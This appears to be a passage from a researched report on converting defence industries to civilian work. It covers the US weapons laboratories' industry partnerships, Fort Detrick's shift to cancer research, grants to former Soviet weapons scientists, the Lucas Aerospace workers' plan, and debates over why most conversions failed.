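Companies wanted exclusive rights to a project's results so that competitors who hadn't paid for the work couldn't use them. The government wanted wide use of inventions that taxpayers had helped fund. The law let the partners keep their results confidential for up to five years, but software companies thought this protection was too weak. They also objected to handing over their source code, the readable version of a program, because a rival could copy it and build on it.

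The department's standard contract also required companies to manufacture the resulting products mainly in the United States, and to pay all the damages if someone sued over a product, even if the laboratory was at fault. Eleven computer companies, including IBM, Apple and Hewlett-Packard, refused these terms. They spent about nine months negotiating a model contract of their own, and the talks moved forward only after three of their chief executives visited the Secretary of Energy. In March 1992 the department agreed to require only that the research take place in the United States. Within a week, the supercomputer maker Cray Research had signed three agreements with Los Alamos.

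The department decided not to fund Cray's next project there after a competitor, Convex, accused the department of favouritism. Such complaints gave it good reason to prefer groups of companies to single ones, but the more companies an agreement included, the longer they tended to argue about who would own the results.

### Why the laboratories needed a public mission

The 1993 study concluded that working for industry could not be the main purpose of the weapons laboratories. Companies wanted the laboratories' help with computing, materials and manufacturing because the government had paid for fifty years of research in those fields, mostly for nuclear weapons. If the laboratories spent their time on companies' immediate problems, that stock of knowledge would run down without being replaced. Some laboratory leaders feared that a goal as vague as "economic competitiveness" would turn the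 laboratories into job shops, taking whatever work came in.

The study argued that a public institution should have a public mission, a goal that benefits everyone but is not profitable enough for companies to pursue alone. Its suggestions included pollution control and energy-efficient transport. According to the study, any one of these was unlikely to attract as much money for as long as nuclear weapons had, though a combination might. It also pointed out that if Washington really wanted cleaner cars, it should fund whoever could do the research best, which might not be a weapons laboratory.

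Others had more drastic plans. George Brown, who chaired the science committee of the House of Representatives, proposed halving the nuclear weapons research budget over four years and spending the savings on civilian technology. Los Alamos would take over all weapons design, and Livermore would become a civilian laboratory. A task force advising the Secretary of Energy thought instead that the three laboratories should concentrate on nuclear defence and shrink as the need for it declined. Erich Bloch, a former director of the National Science Foundation, wanted to cut the laboratories' budgets drastically and make them prove their worth in the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Weapons Labs Seeking Defense Conversion Work Face Hurdles*.

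Mello and Oberteuffer, two local campaigners against nuclear weapons, made the most pessimistic forecast. In *The Conversion of Los Alamos National Laboratory to a Peacetime Mission* (1992), they argued that developing nuclear weapons was incompatible with a growing civilian programme, so the laboratory would have to choose. They wanted it to give up weapons, but others were putting off the decision. The laboratory's managers were trying to keep as much weapons work as possible while advertising their skills elsewhere, a strategy the two thought "almost certain to fail".

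### Stockpile stewardship

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. Without tests, the government needed another way to know whether its ageing warheads still worked, so in late 1993 Congress told the Department of Energy to set up a programme called stockpile stewardship. Scientists would study the warheads with supercomputers, powerful lasers and non-nuclear experiments. In 1995 President Clinton made the programme a condition of American support for a treaty banning all nuclear tests, and decided to keep all three laboratories open. Stewardship soon cost about $4.5 billion a year across the weapons complex.

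The laboratories now had a public, well-funded mission that was close to their existing work and used many of the skills they had been offering to industry. Around the same time, a commission led by Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, reviewed the laboratories. According to Gottlieb's *Weapons Labs*, it warned them against becoming short-term job shops for private companies.

Congress began to phase out the money for partnerships in the 1996 budget. It expected managers to pay for worthwhile projects from their regular research funds instead, and mostly they did not. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2002) followed the money and the agreements over ten years:

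| Fiscal year | Money set aside for partnerships at weapons laboratories and plants | Active CRADAs at 12 Energy Department laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $49 million | 194 |
| 1994 | $206 million | 762 |
| 1995 | $214 million | 1,088 |
| 1996 | $100 million | 1,111 |
| 1998 | $56 million | 838 |
| 2000 | $15 million | 800 |
| 2001 | $0 | 606 |

The number of active agreements fell more slowly than the funding because many projects ran for several years. New agreements dropped from 424 in 1995 to 250 in 1996. At the weapons laboratories, active agreements fell by more than 60 percent after the special funding ended. An earlier GAO report, *Technology Transfer* (2001), found that these laboratories had ended many projects early or made the partner pay the whole cost.

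It is hard to say how much of this decline was due to stewardship. Republicans had won control of Congress in 1994, and many of them disliked subsidies for commercial research whatever the laboratories were doing. The two causes probably reinforced each other, since managers with a large new weapons programme had little reason to fight for the partnerships. Congress later ordered a small pilot scheme to revive cooperation with business, but according to GAO's *Technology Transfer*, the weapons agency did not carry it out in 2001, citing other priorities.

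Companies remained interested in the laboratories. Between 1992 and 2001, contracts under which an outside customer paid the full cost of research rose from 350 to 1,527 at the 12 laboratories, and active licences rose from 189 to 1,720. But under the research contracts, the laboratory's scientists usually worked for the customer rather than alongside it, and the customer normally kept the inventions. GAO thought the laboratories learned less from these contracts than from cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs).

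#### What the patents show

The economists Jaffe and Lerner (2001) took a more favourable view of the reforms in *Reinventing public R&D*. They studied patents from the Department of Energy's laboratories and found that the policy changes of the 1980s had a substantial effect. The laboratories had once produced far fewer patents per research dollar than universities, but they gradually caught up. Unlike universities' patents, the laboratories' patents did not become less valuable on average as their numbers grew, judging by how often later patents cited them.

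This is good evidence that weapons and energy scientists can produce inventions outside their main mission when the rules encourage it. It is weaker evidence about conversion, because a laboratory can double its patents without moving anyone off weapons work, and a patent may never lead to a product. The department could not tell how much industry used its research. Route Fifty's *DOE cannot quantify research lab gains* (2009) reported GAO's finding that, twenty years after the law that created its CRADAs, the department had neither department-wide goals for technology transfer nor reliable data on it.

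### Fort Detrick gives up biological weapons

The nuclear laboratories added civilian work while their weapons mission continued. At Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of American research on biological weapons, the weapons mission ended first. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to confine its biological research to defence, such as vaccines. The army destroyed its stocks of germs over the next few years.

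Fort Detrick then had laboratories it no longer needed, many of them designed for handling dangerous microbes safely. The National Cancer Institute could use them because many scientists at the time suspected that viruses caused a large share of human cancers. Nixon was also about to launch a national campaign against cancer. In October 1971 he went to Fort Detrick and announced that part of it would become a cancer research centre.

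The land and buildings were easier to transfer than the people. The cancer institute took over several dozen buildings on about 70 acres. In 1972, more than two years after Nixon's order, it hired a private company, Litton Bionetics, to run the centre, so army scientists did not simply transfer with their laboratories. The army kept the rest of the base, where its medical research institute for infectious diseases still studies some of the same germs for defence.

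Fort Detrick was a lasting success as a site conversion. The cancer centre is now a national laboratory, and the United States has not resumed making biological weapons. The site was easier to convert than Livermore would have been, for several reasons. Nixon's advisers had concluded that biological weapons had little military value, so the armed services had less to lose. The new work suited the buildings, and a civilian agency with a growing budget was ready to pay for it. But the remaining defensive research carries risks, because testing a vaccine against anthrax requires keeping anthrax. In 2008 the FBI concluded that a researcher at the army institute had carried out the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, which killed five people. He died before he could stand trial.

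### Grants for former Soviet weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union collapsed, tens of thousands of scientists who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons were earning very little, and sometimes nothing for months. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994.

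The centre paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. Groups of scientists proposed projects through their institutes, their governments approved the proposals, and the donor countries chose which to fund. The centre paid the scientists' wages directly so that their institutes could not keep the money. The scientists could stay at their institutes, often working in the same field.

Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber tested whether Western grants reduced the risk of Russian scientists working for rogue states in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (*International Security*, 2005). They surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About 20 percent said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria. Those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so.

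The survey is valuable because hardly anyone else had asked the scientists. But it measured what they said they would consider, and far fewer may have received or accepted an offer. Donors also did not award grants at random, so the scientists who won them may already have had better prospects or closer ties to Western colleagues, which would have made a job in North Korea less attractive with or without a grant.

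Ina Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) avoids the second problem. It examines a different programme, in which the financier George Soros gave emergency grants to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists soon after the collapse. Each grant was about $500, a large sum for a Russian researcher at the time. To qualify, a scientist needed a minimum number of recent publications in leading journals. Ganguli compared scientists who just met this requirement with those who just missed it. The two groups should have been much alike apart from the grant, so later differences between them were probably due to the money.

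The grants more than doubled the number of papers that scientists near the cut-off went on to publish. They also made people more likely to remain in science, and the effects lasted for years. This is the strongest evidence that a small sum, paid quickly and directly to individuals, can keep a research community together when its usual funding disappears. However, the grants went to scientists in general, did not require anyone to leave weapons work, and arrived when salaries had almost vanished. A researcher with a secure, well-paid job would have much less reason to change plans for a modest grant.

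#### Where the money went

In 1999 American auditors at GAO questioned who was receiving the money in a related Department of Energy programme meant to find commercial work for weapons scientists. Of the $63.5 million spent by mid-1998, only 37 percent had reached institutes in the former Soviet Union. Most of the rest had gone to the department's own laboratories, including Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, which helped run the projects.

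GAO reviewed the Moscow centre's grants in 2001 and found that many of the scientists worked on their civilian projects part-time, and that the State Department did not monitor what they did for their institutes during the rest of the week. A grant could therefore keep someone from going abroad without ending that person's weapons work at home. That would meet the donors' main aim of preventing emigration, but it would not count as conversion by the standard used for arms factories.

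In 2007 GAO reviewed the Energy Department's programme again, examining 97 projects that involved about 6,450 scientists. More than half of the scientists claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction, and some were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Russia's economy had recovered by then, and officials at several institutes said they no longer saw their scientists as a proliferation risk. Some institutes were using the grants to recruit and keep younger researchers. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the International Science and Technology Center, which later moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan.

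## What did workers achieve when they wrote the conversion plan?

Governments or managers designed most of the conversion programmes described so far. Employees at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft components, wrote their own. In January 1976 they published a plan for about 150 products that the company could make instead of dismissing people, but Lucas never adopted it.

### The Combine Committee

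Lucas Aerospace belonged to Lucas Industries, a large and profitable maker of car parts. It built fuel systems, generators and flight controls in small batches, and about half of its work was military. The work required an unusually skilled workforce. Elliott (1977) counts 2,000 engineers, designers and technicians among about 13,000 employees in *The Lucas Aerospace Workers' Campaign*. Elliott, a physicist who advised the shop stewards without pay, wrote as a supporter of their campaign.

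The company employed 18,000 people in 1970. *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* (McLoughlin, 2017) reports that employees blamed job losses on mergers that a Labour government had encouraged in the 1960s. When Rolls-Royce, a major customer, went bankrupt in 1971, the company lost another 2,000 jobs almost immediately.

The employees belonged to thirteen unions at 17 sites, so management could deal with each group separately. To prevent this, shop stewards (workplace representatives elected by union members) began meeting across the sites in 1969. They formed a Combine Committee on which every site had one vote. The Committee proved useful in 1972, when management locked out the workers at Burnley, the largest site, during a pay dispute. The workers occupied the factory and won with help from the other sites. Lucas met the Combine several times but never formally recognised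 it as a negotiating body.

In November 1974 a delegation met Tony Benn, the industry secretary in a new Labour government, to discuss nationalising the company. Benn warned them that military and aerospace work would probably shrink and suggested they think about other products. The stewards wanted defence cuts, as most of their unions did, but they didn't want the cuts to put their members out of work.

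### Writing the plan

The Combine first asked 180 universities, unions, experts and other organisations for ideas. Only three sent anything useful, according to Smith's *Socially Useful Production* (2014), a history of the movement that grew out of the plan.

The Combine then sent its own members a questionnaire through the stewards, and people at each plant discussed what equipment and skills they had and what they could make with them. Project teams developed the suggestions, and the Combine circulated technical reviews on energy, transport and medical equipment. The stewards also talked to community groups and possible customers. The work took about a year.

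Most of the plan came from the workforce, though the appropriate technology movement, which favoured small, environmentally friendly machines, did influence it. *This Day in Labor History*, a January 2026 anniversary essay from Lawyers, Guns & Money, describes the plan as an outlet of that movement, but many of the Combine's letters had gone to the movement and produced very little.

The stewards wanted Lucas to introduce new products gradually as military orders fell, but did not expect it to leave aerospace. They also wanted it to retrain people during slack periods instead of dismissing them, and to have engineers and shop-floor workers design and build things together.

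The workers gave management only an outline focused on twelve products, because they feared management would take the profitable ideas and ignore the rest. They chose products that several sites would have to make together, so that Lucas couldn't divide the workforce by satisfying one factory. This protected the Combine's unity but made it harder for a willing local manager to start alone.

### What they proposed to make

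A heat pump moves heat from outside into a building. Lucas already had experience with the technology. In September 1976 the local managers at Burnley agreed to develop heat pumps, and the site built two prototypes powered by natural gas, which were tested in council houses in Milton Keynes. This was the closest the plan came to conversion inside the company, but Lucas did not put the heat pumps into full production. Other firms now sell them in large numbers. The stewards had spotted a promising product but had not invented it, since some American homes already had heat pumps in the 1950s.

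In the hybrid power pack, a petrol engine charged batteries, which powered an electric motor that drove the vehicle. The engine ran at a constant speed, which saved fuel and reduced pollution. Ferdinand Porsche had built cars on this principle around 1900. Toyota brought out the first mass-produced hybrid car, the Prius, in 1997, and there is no sign that the Prius drew on the Lucas design. In the 1970s the vehicle would have had to carry heavy lead-acid batteries, so Lucas might well have lost money if it had started production then.

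The road-rail vehicle was a light bus with rubber tyres that could also run on railway tracks. It could climb steeper slopes than a train, so a poor country could build a railway without levelling as much ground. The idea came from Richard Fletcher of North East London Polytechnic, who had answered the Combine's letter, and the polytechnic helped build a prototype. The bus was most useful as publicity. It toured factories and shopping centres with other prototypes on board, but no British company put it into production. A British railway company had run a similar bus in the 1930s, and Smith mentions that another was tested in Japan in 2008.

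The plan's most conventional product, a retarder, may have had the best commercial case. A retarder is an electromagnetic brake that helps a heavy vehicle slow down without overheating its ordinary brakes. Only about a tenth of Britain's 75,000 buses and coaches had one, and new European rules were about to require better braking. A coach crash in Yorkshire had killed 32 people in 1975, and the *Sunday Times* had suggested that a retarder might have prevented it.

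Les Huckfield, a junior industry minister, later told the House of Commons that government departments were already working on many of the technologies in the plan. That suggests the stewards had chosen sensible fields, but also that much of the later progress in those fields would have happened without the plan.

### Management refuses

Lucas replied in April 1976 that it would stay in aerospace and defence. It could not "accept that aircraft, military and civil, do not have a social utility". It offered to discuss ideas with representatives at each site but would not discuss the plan with the Combine. *The Engineer*, a fairly conservative trade magazine, accused Lucas of throwing away potentially profitable ideas.

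The company had a commercial reason to refuse. It expected military orders to bring in £200 million over the next ten years, and it said the recent defence cuts had hardly affected it. McLoughlin thinks the company had a point, since the government planned to reduce the aerospace workforce by only about 4 percent between 1975 and 1980. The stewards had assumed that military work was about to shrink, but at Lucas it was shrinking much less than they thought.

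Many members of the Combine believed that the directors mainly wanted to protect their right to decide what the company made. Lucas's conduct supports this view. If the company had only doubted the products, it could have met the workers who wrote the plan and explained why. It took three years to do so, and then only in a television studio, after the plan had become famous.

### The unions and the government

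Benn might have pressed the company harder, but he moved to the energy department in June 1975, before the stewards had finished the plan. His successors told the Combine to work through the official unions.

The official unions were divided. The Trades Union Congress, the national federation, encouraged the Combine in November 1976, then apologised when a member union complained that it had bypassed the recognised unions. The Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions, which insisted on handling the industry's contacts with ministers, declined to recognise the Combine in 1978 because its constitution did not provide for such bodies. TASS, the technicians' union, had asked Lucas during the 1976 pay talks how much it would spend on alternative products, but the union's general secretary later stated in a circular that the plan was not union policy.

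Hansard's *Lucas Aerospace*, the official record of a Commons debate in February 1979, shows how ministers used this division. Huckfield said that one level of the unions was urging his department forward while another urged it back. He praised the stewards and said he had supported their nomination for the Nobel Peace Prize. But in 1977 he had given his party a list of objections. He wrote that conversion would take about five years and heavy investment, and that it should not take work from people already making similar civilian goods. He also valued the arms industry's exports, then worth about £850 million a year.

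These were reasonable objections to doing it quickly, but weaker reasons for doing nothing. Labour MPs asked why the government could not at least pay for a feasibility study. Two days after the debate, ministers, managers and unions finally met together, but they made little progress, and Labour lost the general election in May.

### Did the campaign save jobs?

The clearest success came before the plan was finished. In June 1975 Lucas wanted to stop making ball screws, precision parts used in machine tools, for customers outside aerospace. This threatened 480 jobs at Hemel Hempstead. The stewards wrote a 40-page study of the market, which they thought was booming. They also banned overtime and threatened to occupy the plant. Management reversed its decision, and nobody lost a job. Lucas already had customers waiting for the ball screws, so the stewards only had to defend an existing civilian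 business.

In February 1977 Lucas announced 1,100 redundancies. The workforce banned overtime and stopped some parts from moving between factories, and by November the company had not made any of the redundancies. But early in 1978 it announced it would close its sites in Liverpool, Bradford and Coventry.

Albury (1979), in *Alternative plans and revolutionary strategy*, calculated that 1,500 of the 2,000 threatened jobs on Merseyside were lost and that government investment saved the rest. The debate in Hansard largely supports this. The government had offered about £8 million in grants and new factories for Liverpool and Bradford, and Huckfield admitted there would still be a net loss of jobs. By 1979 the company had around 11,000 employees.

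The campaign probably delayed redundancies and may have prevented some, although the overtime bans seem to have done more than the new products. Publicity for the plan may also have made ministers more willing to pay for factories, but Labour was already subsidising employment in places like Merseyside.

Albury, a revolutionary socialist, thought that the plan had distracted the stewards from ordinary union work and that manual workers had taken almost no part in it. The evidence for the first charge is weak, because British shop stewards were becoming less militant at many companies that had no plan. The second charge is stronger. Elliott describes project teams at every site and a meeting of more than 200 employees at Burnley, but also says that the Combine Committee did most of the work in the first year or so. In 1977 manual workers at five sites formed a rival committee, and the Combine's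 newspaper said the company had encouraged it.

In 1981 Lucas dismissed Mike Cooley, a senior design engineer and the plan's best-known author. Holtwell (2018), in *Bringing Back The Lucas Plan*, calls this retaliation for union organising. By then the Combine was exhausted, and the new Conservative government had no interest in helping it.

### The London workshops

Cooley soon tried the same ideas with a sympathetic funder. Labour won control of the Greater London Council in 1981 and set up the Greater London Enterprise Board to invest in local firms. Cooley became its technology director. The board spent £4 million on five Technology Networks, workshops where anyone could use machine tools and get technical help to develop a product. Two served parts of the city, and the other three specialised in energy, transport and new technology.

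The workshops produced many prototypes, but few became products. Some computer equipment and toys for schools were manufactured locally, and investors in Germany and Italy backed an electric bicycle. Engineers also designed controls that reduced the energy use of the large refrigerators at the council's headquarters, but refrigerator makers turned the design down because they would have lost profitable maintenance contracts. Smith writes that many other products looked saleable, but the board could not afford to put them into production, and private investors either did not come forward or refused to manufacture in London.

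The energy workshop concluded that London needed money to install existing inventions much more than it needed new ones. It began offering energy advice to households and campaigning for public spending on insulation and heating. Some of the board's managers wanted the workshops to concentrate on products that would sell, while many staff thought involving local people mattered more. They had little time to settle the argument before Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the council in 1986.

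### Was it a good plan?

In a 1983 *Marxism Today* review of a history of the plan, Grahame Thompson argued that the stewards had proposed too many products and had not shown that any of them would make money. McLoughlin largely agrees, adding that the stewards never worked out where the new market would come from. Even Elliott says that about half the products would not have been profitable in the ordinary sense. The stewards thought marketing was the company's job and hoped the health service and local councils would buy much of what they designed.

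Others blame the stewards' lack of power over investment. Brian Padgett helped run a service that grew out of the London workshops and matched inventions with manufacturers. He said many of the Lucas designs were viable but depended on managers and investors who did not want them.

The experience of the London workshops supports both views. The workshops had friendly managers and still struggled to sell their products, so hostility at Lucas cannot have been the whole problem. But they also had too little money to put a good prototype into production. Lucas Industries, which made a pre-tax profit of £56 million in 1976, could have done so. A few of the 150 products probably deserved a serious trial at Lucas.

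The plan was much more successful as an example. Cooley had wanted to "inflame the imaginations of others", and stewards at Vickers, Chrysler and several other companies drew up similar proposals. In West Germany, metalworkers at a number of firms set up groups to design alternative products. Scandinavian researchers drew on the Lucas plan when they worked with unions on computer systems that would preserve workers' skills. Most of these groups met the same resistance, though, and few of their products reached the market.

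The plan's fiftieth anniversary has brought new calls to repeat it. In *Peaceful Alternatives to the Military Industrial Complex*, Schofield (2025) welcomes the interest but warns that the arms industry has changed dramatically since the 1970s. Military budgets are also rising, so arms companies have even less reason than Lucas did to look for other work.

### What the stewards lacked

The government had more influence over Lucas than the stewards did. It bought the company's equipment, gave it grants and deferred its taxes. It could have tried to use that influence through a planning agreement, in which a company would discuss its long-term plans with ministers and unions. But these agreements were voluntary, and Lucas had not signed one by February 1979. The stewards had no part in negotiating the £8 million for Liverpool and Bradford, since the department normally kept such talks confidential.

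The stewards knew what the factories could make, had a detailed proposal, and had members at many sites who would take industrial action together. But they did not own the factories, had no customer committed to buying the new products, and had no legal right to bargain over what the company made. An overtime ban could make redundancies expensive for Lucas but not force it to build heat pumps.

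## Why did most conversions fail, and what did the successes share?

The directors of Lucas Aerospace rejected their workers' plan, so the case is little evidence of how a willing arms maker would have fared. Many American managers were willing to convert, but most of their ventures also failed. Some economists think the companies had become too specialised to do anything else. Others think the outcome depends on the state of the economy, or that planning began too late while governments rewarded firms for staying in weapons. A simpler explanation is that new products take longer than anyone allowed. A government that blames specialisation should let arms makers shrink, while one that blames late planning should make them plan earlier.

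### Were the firms too specialised?

Murray Weidenbaum, who had chaired President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, argued in *The Future Of The U.S. Defense Industry* (1992) that designing weapons and running a civilian business take fundamentally different abilities. He thought contractors did not know enough about commercial products, production methods, distribution, finance or customers. He saw many failures and few successes, if any, and advised companies to ignore calls for conversion and get rid of their excess capacity.

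Adelman and Augustine argued that the return to peace in 1945 was only reconversion. If they were right, it fits this view, even though it looks like a counterexample. Both men had ties to the arms business, though. Augustine chaired Martin Marietta, a large contractor, and Adelman had run the government's arms control agency. In a review, Morrison called their book, *The Defense Revolution*, "indignantly supportive" of the industry.

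The way the Pentagon bought weapons explains a good deal of the specialisation. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays a company's costs and adds a profit, so an expensive design does the company little harm. Engineers learn to push performance to the limit and to build a few complicated things slowly. In 1990, according to *Defense Companies*, Boeing was building about twelve 737 airliners a month but planned to finish its share of only one B-2 bomber a month. The Pentagon also employed more than 25,000 auditors, investigators and inspectors, and contractors needed tens of thousands of their own staff to answer them. Many companies kept their civilian divisions separate to spare them this overhead.

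AlliedSignal, an aerospace supplier, shows how a habit of high costs could hurt a good product. It made electronic controls for trains and dominated the North American market for about fifteen years. But it never had enough orders to justify a separate division, so the same organisation made both train controls and military equipment. Company officials thought the military attitude to costs had "infected" the transit work. The business barely broke even, and AlliedSignal sold it in 1988.

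#### A survey of 973 plants

Most of this evidence comes from large companies that assembled whole weapons. Kelley and Watkins (1998), in *Are Defense and Non-Defense Manufacturing Practices All That Different?*, also looked at the factories that supplied them. In 1991 they surveyed a random sample of 973 American plants in 21 industries that do a lot of machining (cutting and shaping metal with precision tools). These industries made about half of the durable goods the country bought for defence.

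Of the plants studied, 48.8 percent did some defence work, which would be nearly 40,000 plants nationally. The median plant in that group sold only 15 percent of its output to defence, and 80.4 percent sold most of their output to commercial customers. Almost two-thirds did defence work only for other contractors and never sold directly to the Pentagon.

Companies often did military and commercial work on the same machines. Electroid, a New Jersey maker of brakes and clutches, moved parts for military, aerospace and nuclear customers round the factory in blue bins and everything else in tan ones. A worker could spend an hour on a military part and the next hour on one for a packaging machine. Electroid used the blue bins to remind workers to follow the stricter written instructions for those parts.

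The survey also found that by 1991, 66 percent of the plants with defence work in these industries used computer-controlled machine tools, compared with 50 percent of those without. Economists had argued that contractors without real competition would put off buying new equipment, and a Pentagon review in 1976 had found that contractors used much less capital per dollar of sales than other manufacturers. Kelley and Watkins give some of the credit for the defence plants' higher rate to Pentagon programmes that helped suppliers modernise.

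The survey left out electronics, communications equipment, computers, tanks and shipbuilding, where conversion may be harder. It also covered only one point in time. A plant that sells 15 percent of its output to the military and the rest to factories and farms already has a civilian business, but that does not show whether a tank plant could start one. About a third of the military goods by value came from plants that did at least 80 percent of their work for defence.

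So specialisation was a serious problem for a minority of plants, and those plants tended to be the ones that politicians and campaigners wanted to convert. Parts makers found conversion easier. Sundstrand, an Illinois company that made generators and other aircraft equipment, cut the defence share of its business from as much as 60 percent to 25 percent in the five years to 1990.

Specialisation only partly explains even the best-known failures. Boeing and Rohr left the American rail car market, but so did Pullman and Budd, which had built rail cars for generations. If the established companies could not make enough money there either, the market must have been part of the problem.

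### Does the economy decide?

Goldman and Kapstein think that conversion happens when labour and capital move to new uses anywhere in the economy, and that researchers should not focus on individual plants. They argue that labour and capital move faster when general demand is higher. A government can raise demand through tax cuts, lower interest rates, civilian purchases, payments to displaced workers and export promotion. They write that conversions of particular plants do occur but are probably "statistically insignificant".

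The aftermath of America's wars fits this fairly well. Markusen and Hill report that military spending fell from 39 percent of national output to 3 percent after the Second World War, but unemployment reached only 4 percent. The cuts after Korea and Vietnam were far smaller, but both contributed to recessions. Unemployment rose to almost 7 percent after Korea and nearly doubled over 1970 and 1971.

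Markusen and Hill draw a different lesson from the same figures. They note that the government had been planning for peace since 1943, whereas no such programme existed after Korea, and Richard Nixon rejected the plans Lyndon Johnson had left him. The years after the Second World War had both careful planning and strong pent-up demand, so we cannot tell from them which mattered more. But officials abandoned the planning for individual plants, which favours Goldman and Kapstein.

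The 1990s are a better test, because the economy was strong for most of the decade. The Defense Conversion Commission, which Congress had set up to advise on the cuts, concluded that they posed no extraordinary problems for the nation, according to Sparks, an army officer who studied its work. That was probably right about the nation, but *A Just Transition?* (Powers and Markusen 1999) estimated that a majority of workers who had lost defence jobs since 1987 were earning less than before in work that did not use their skills, and that a sizeable minority had lost half their earnings or more. No national survey had followed these workers, so the estimate combines several local studies with interviews. If the estimate is roughly right, most of these workers found new jobs in a strong economy, but much of their expertise went unused.

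Demand for the particular product seems to matter at least as much as demand in general. In the early 1990s, military aircraft companies could move engineers and do subcontract work for airliners because Boeing and McDonnell Douglas had huge backlogs of civilian orders. *Defense Companies* calls this good luck, but Fort Worth, St Louis, Long Island and Los Angeles still had heavy job losses.

The economy also cannot explain why some companies relied much less on military sales than others in the same country at the same time. *Defense Conversion: a Tale of Two Methods*, a 1996 article in the Christian Science Monitor, reports that Rockwell, Hughes and TRW had each brought military sales below 40 percent of total sales, while Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and McDonnell Douglas remained above 70 percent. Some of this difference came from the businesses the companies already owned, and some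 came from their own choices.

### Did planning come too late?

Seymour Melman thought the choice was largely the government's. The American Prospect summarises his view that the Defense Department had become something like a planning ministry for much of American industry, deciding what companies made and drawing capital and engineers away from civilian work. A company used to this arrangement would not voluntarily prepare to leave it.

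Melman therefore wanted a law requiring every large military plant to set up an alternative-use committee, with managers and workers equally represented. The committee would plan civilian products well before the military orders ended. Like Weidenbaum, he thought military contracts had taught managers and engineers habits that would ruin a civilian business, so they would have to retrain. Congress considered several such bills and passed none.

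Markusen and Hill wanted to make such planning a condition of military contracts. They also proposed large public programmes in transport, energy, housing and the environment, so that the converted plants would have something to sell. A temporary Office of Economic Conversion would have run the effort.

The government did very little of this. Contracts included generous allowances for research that might be useful to the military, but nothing for planning civilian work. When Congress finally voted $200 million in 1990 to help workers and communities, it sent the money through the Pentagon, which could keep whatever it did not pass on. By March 1992, only $6 million of the $150 million meant for retraining had reached state programmes, and workers could use the money only after they had lost their jobs.

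Meanwhile the government was making it more attractive to stay in weapons. In *The Defense Monopoly*, Sapolsky and Gholz describe a 1993 dinner, later called the "Last Supper", where the deputy defence secretary, William Perry, told contractors that the industry had to restructure. A wave of mergers followed, while Ford, IBM and General Electric sold defence divisions. When Northrop bought Grumman, it stopped Grumman's conversion efforts on Long Island, according to the Christian Science Monitor. Loral did much the same at Librascope in Los Angeles.

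This complicates the argument about specialisation. Some companies had become specialised with the Pentagon's help, and the mergers that followed Kelley and Watkins's survey probably made the largest contractors more specialised than in 1991.

In *The Weak Case for Conversion Legislation* (1990), Weidenbaum argued that transferring defence technology to civilian uses would be difficult and a bad aim for public policy. Seven years later, in *US Defense Firms Dodged the Budget Bullet*, he noted with satisfaction that contractors had come through the cuts in good shape without asking for bailouts. He was judging by how the companies fared, though. Powers and Markusen agree that profits and share prices stayed high, but they object that workers suffered as a result.

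Early planning has a poor record too. The wartime studies of individual plants started two years before the war ended and still came to nothing. American campaigns by communities and unions to convert threatened plants had not succeeded once by the end of 1991, according to *Defense Companies*. German law encourages alternatives to layoffs, but planners there also had trouble moving defence companies directly into commercial markets. They were looking instead for work the government would buy, such as environmental cleanup.

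However, none of these efforts gave the planners control of the plant or money to invest in it. The United States has never tried Melman's full proposal, a compulsory plan followed by public orders. It may have been a good idea, but there is no known case of it working.

### How long does a new product take?

Advocates of conversion usually thought a plant could have a civilian product on the market within one or two years. In his edited collection *Economic Adjustment And Conversion Of Defense Industries*, Lynch (1987) put the minimum for an entirely new product at five years. The company has to develop the product, test it and find buyers, and it earns nothing from the product for most of that time.

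Boeing's experience supports this estimate. The company rushed its rail cars into service about four years after the first order and then had to keep repairing them. Raytheon took longer with the microwave oven. Its engineers had the idea just after the war, but the company made no serious effort to sell ovens to households until it bought Amana in 1965.

American carmakers switched to weapons much faster in 1942, but the government guaranteed to buy their output and often supplied a finished design, so they had to learn how to make the product but not work out what people wanted. This suggests that retooling a factory is often the quicker part of conversion, and that most of the five years is spent on design, testing and sales.

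Goldman and Kapstein found that most of the new civilian businesses were gone within five years. If the estimate is right that a new product takes at least five years to establish, many firms left around the time they could first have expected a profit. Their early exit is therefore weak evidence that they could never have learned to run a civilian business, though they may have been right to leave, because a business that loses money for four years may go on losing it.

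Companies differed in how long they could afford to wait for civilian projects to make money. By the early 1990s, many contractors were carrying heavy debts from their expansion under Reagan. Northrop and McDonnell Douglas had reportedly spent $750 million of their own money on a fighter competition they lost. General Electric had plenty of money but demanded an unusually high return. It sold one of its civilian projects from the 1970s, a device for separating oil from water, just as the project was starting to make money, because the profit was small by the company's standards.

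Melman's committees would have helped with this problem, because a plant that starts planning three years before its orders end has to survive three fewer years without orders. The two explanations are therefore more compatible than their supporters tended to admit.

### People, money and factories

Most of these arguments concern factories, which were the hardest resource to convert. The American record looks quite different if we judge each kind of resource separately, as Brzoska did.

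Economists use the term asset specificity for how much value a resource loses when it is moved from the use it was built for. Money has none, because a government can spend a dollar saved on tanks on anything, although most of the American military savings in the 1990s went to reducing the deficit. A machine tool that can cut parts for trucks as well as tanks has little. A submarine yard has a great deal, and so does some of the equipment Brzoska includes, such as chemical weapons, which are mainly a disposal problem.

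Converting military land to other uses worked surprisingly well. The Pentagon's Office of Economic Adjustment counted 158,104 new jobs at about 100 former military bases over three decades, compared with 93,424 civilian jobs lost. The office was assessing its own work, Markusen and Hill note limitations in its method, and some of the new jobs would have appeared somewhere else anyway. But many kinds of tenant can use an airfield or a set of barracks, and they need not be the army's former staff.

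Workers could move to other work more easily than plants could, but often for lower pay. Defence-related employment in private companies fell from 3.5 million in 1987 to 2.1 million in 1996, and most of the people who lost those jobs seem to have found others. The pay cuts that Powers and Markusen describe are only a rough measure of how specific the workers' skills were, because defence workers had also earned more than similar workers elsewhere, partly through their unions.

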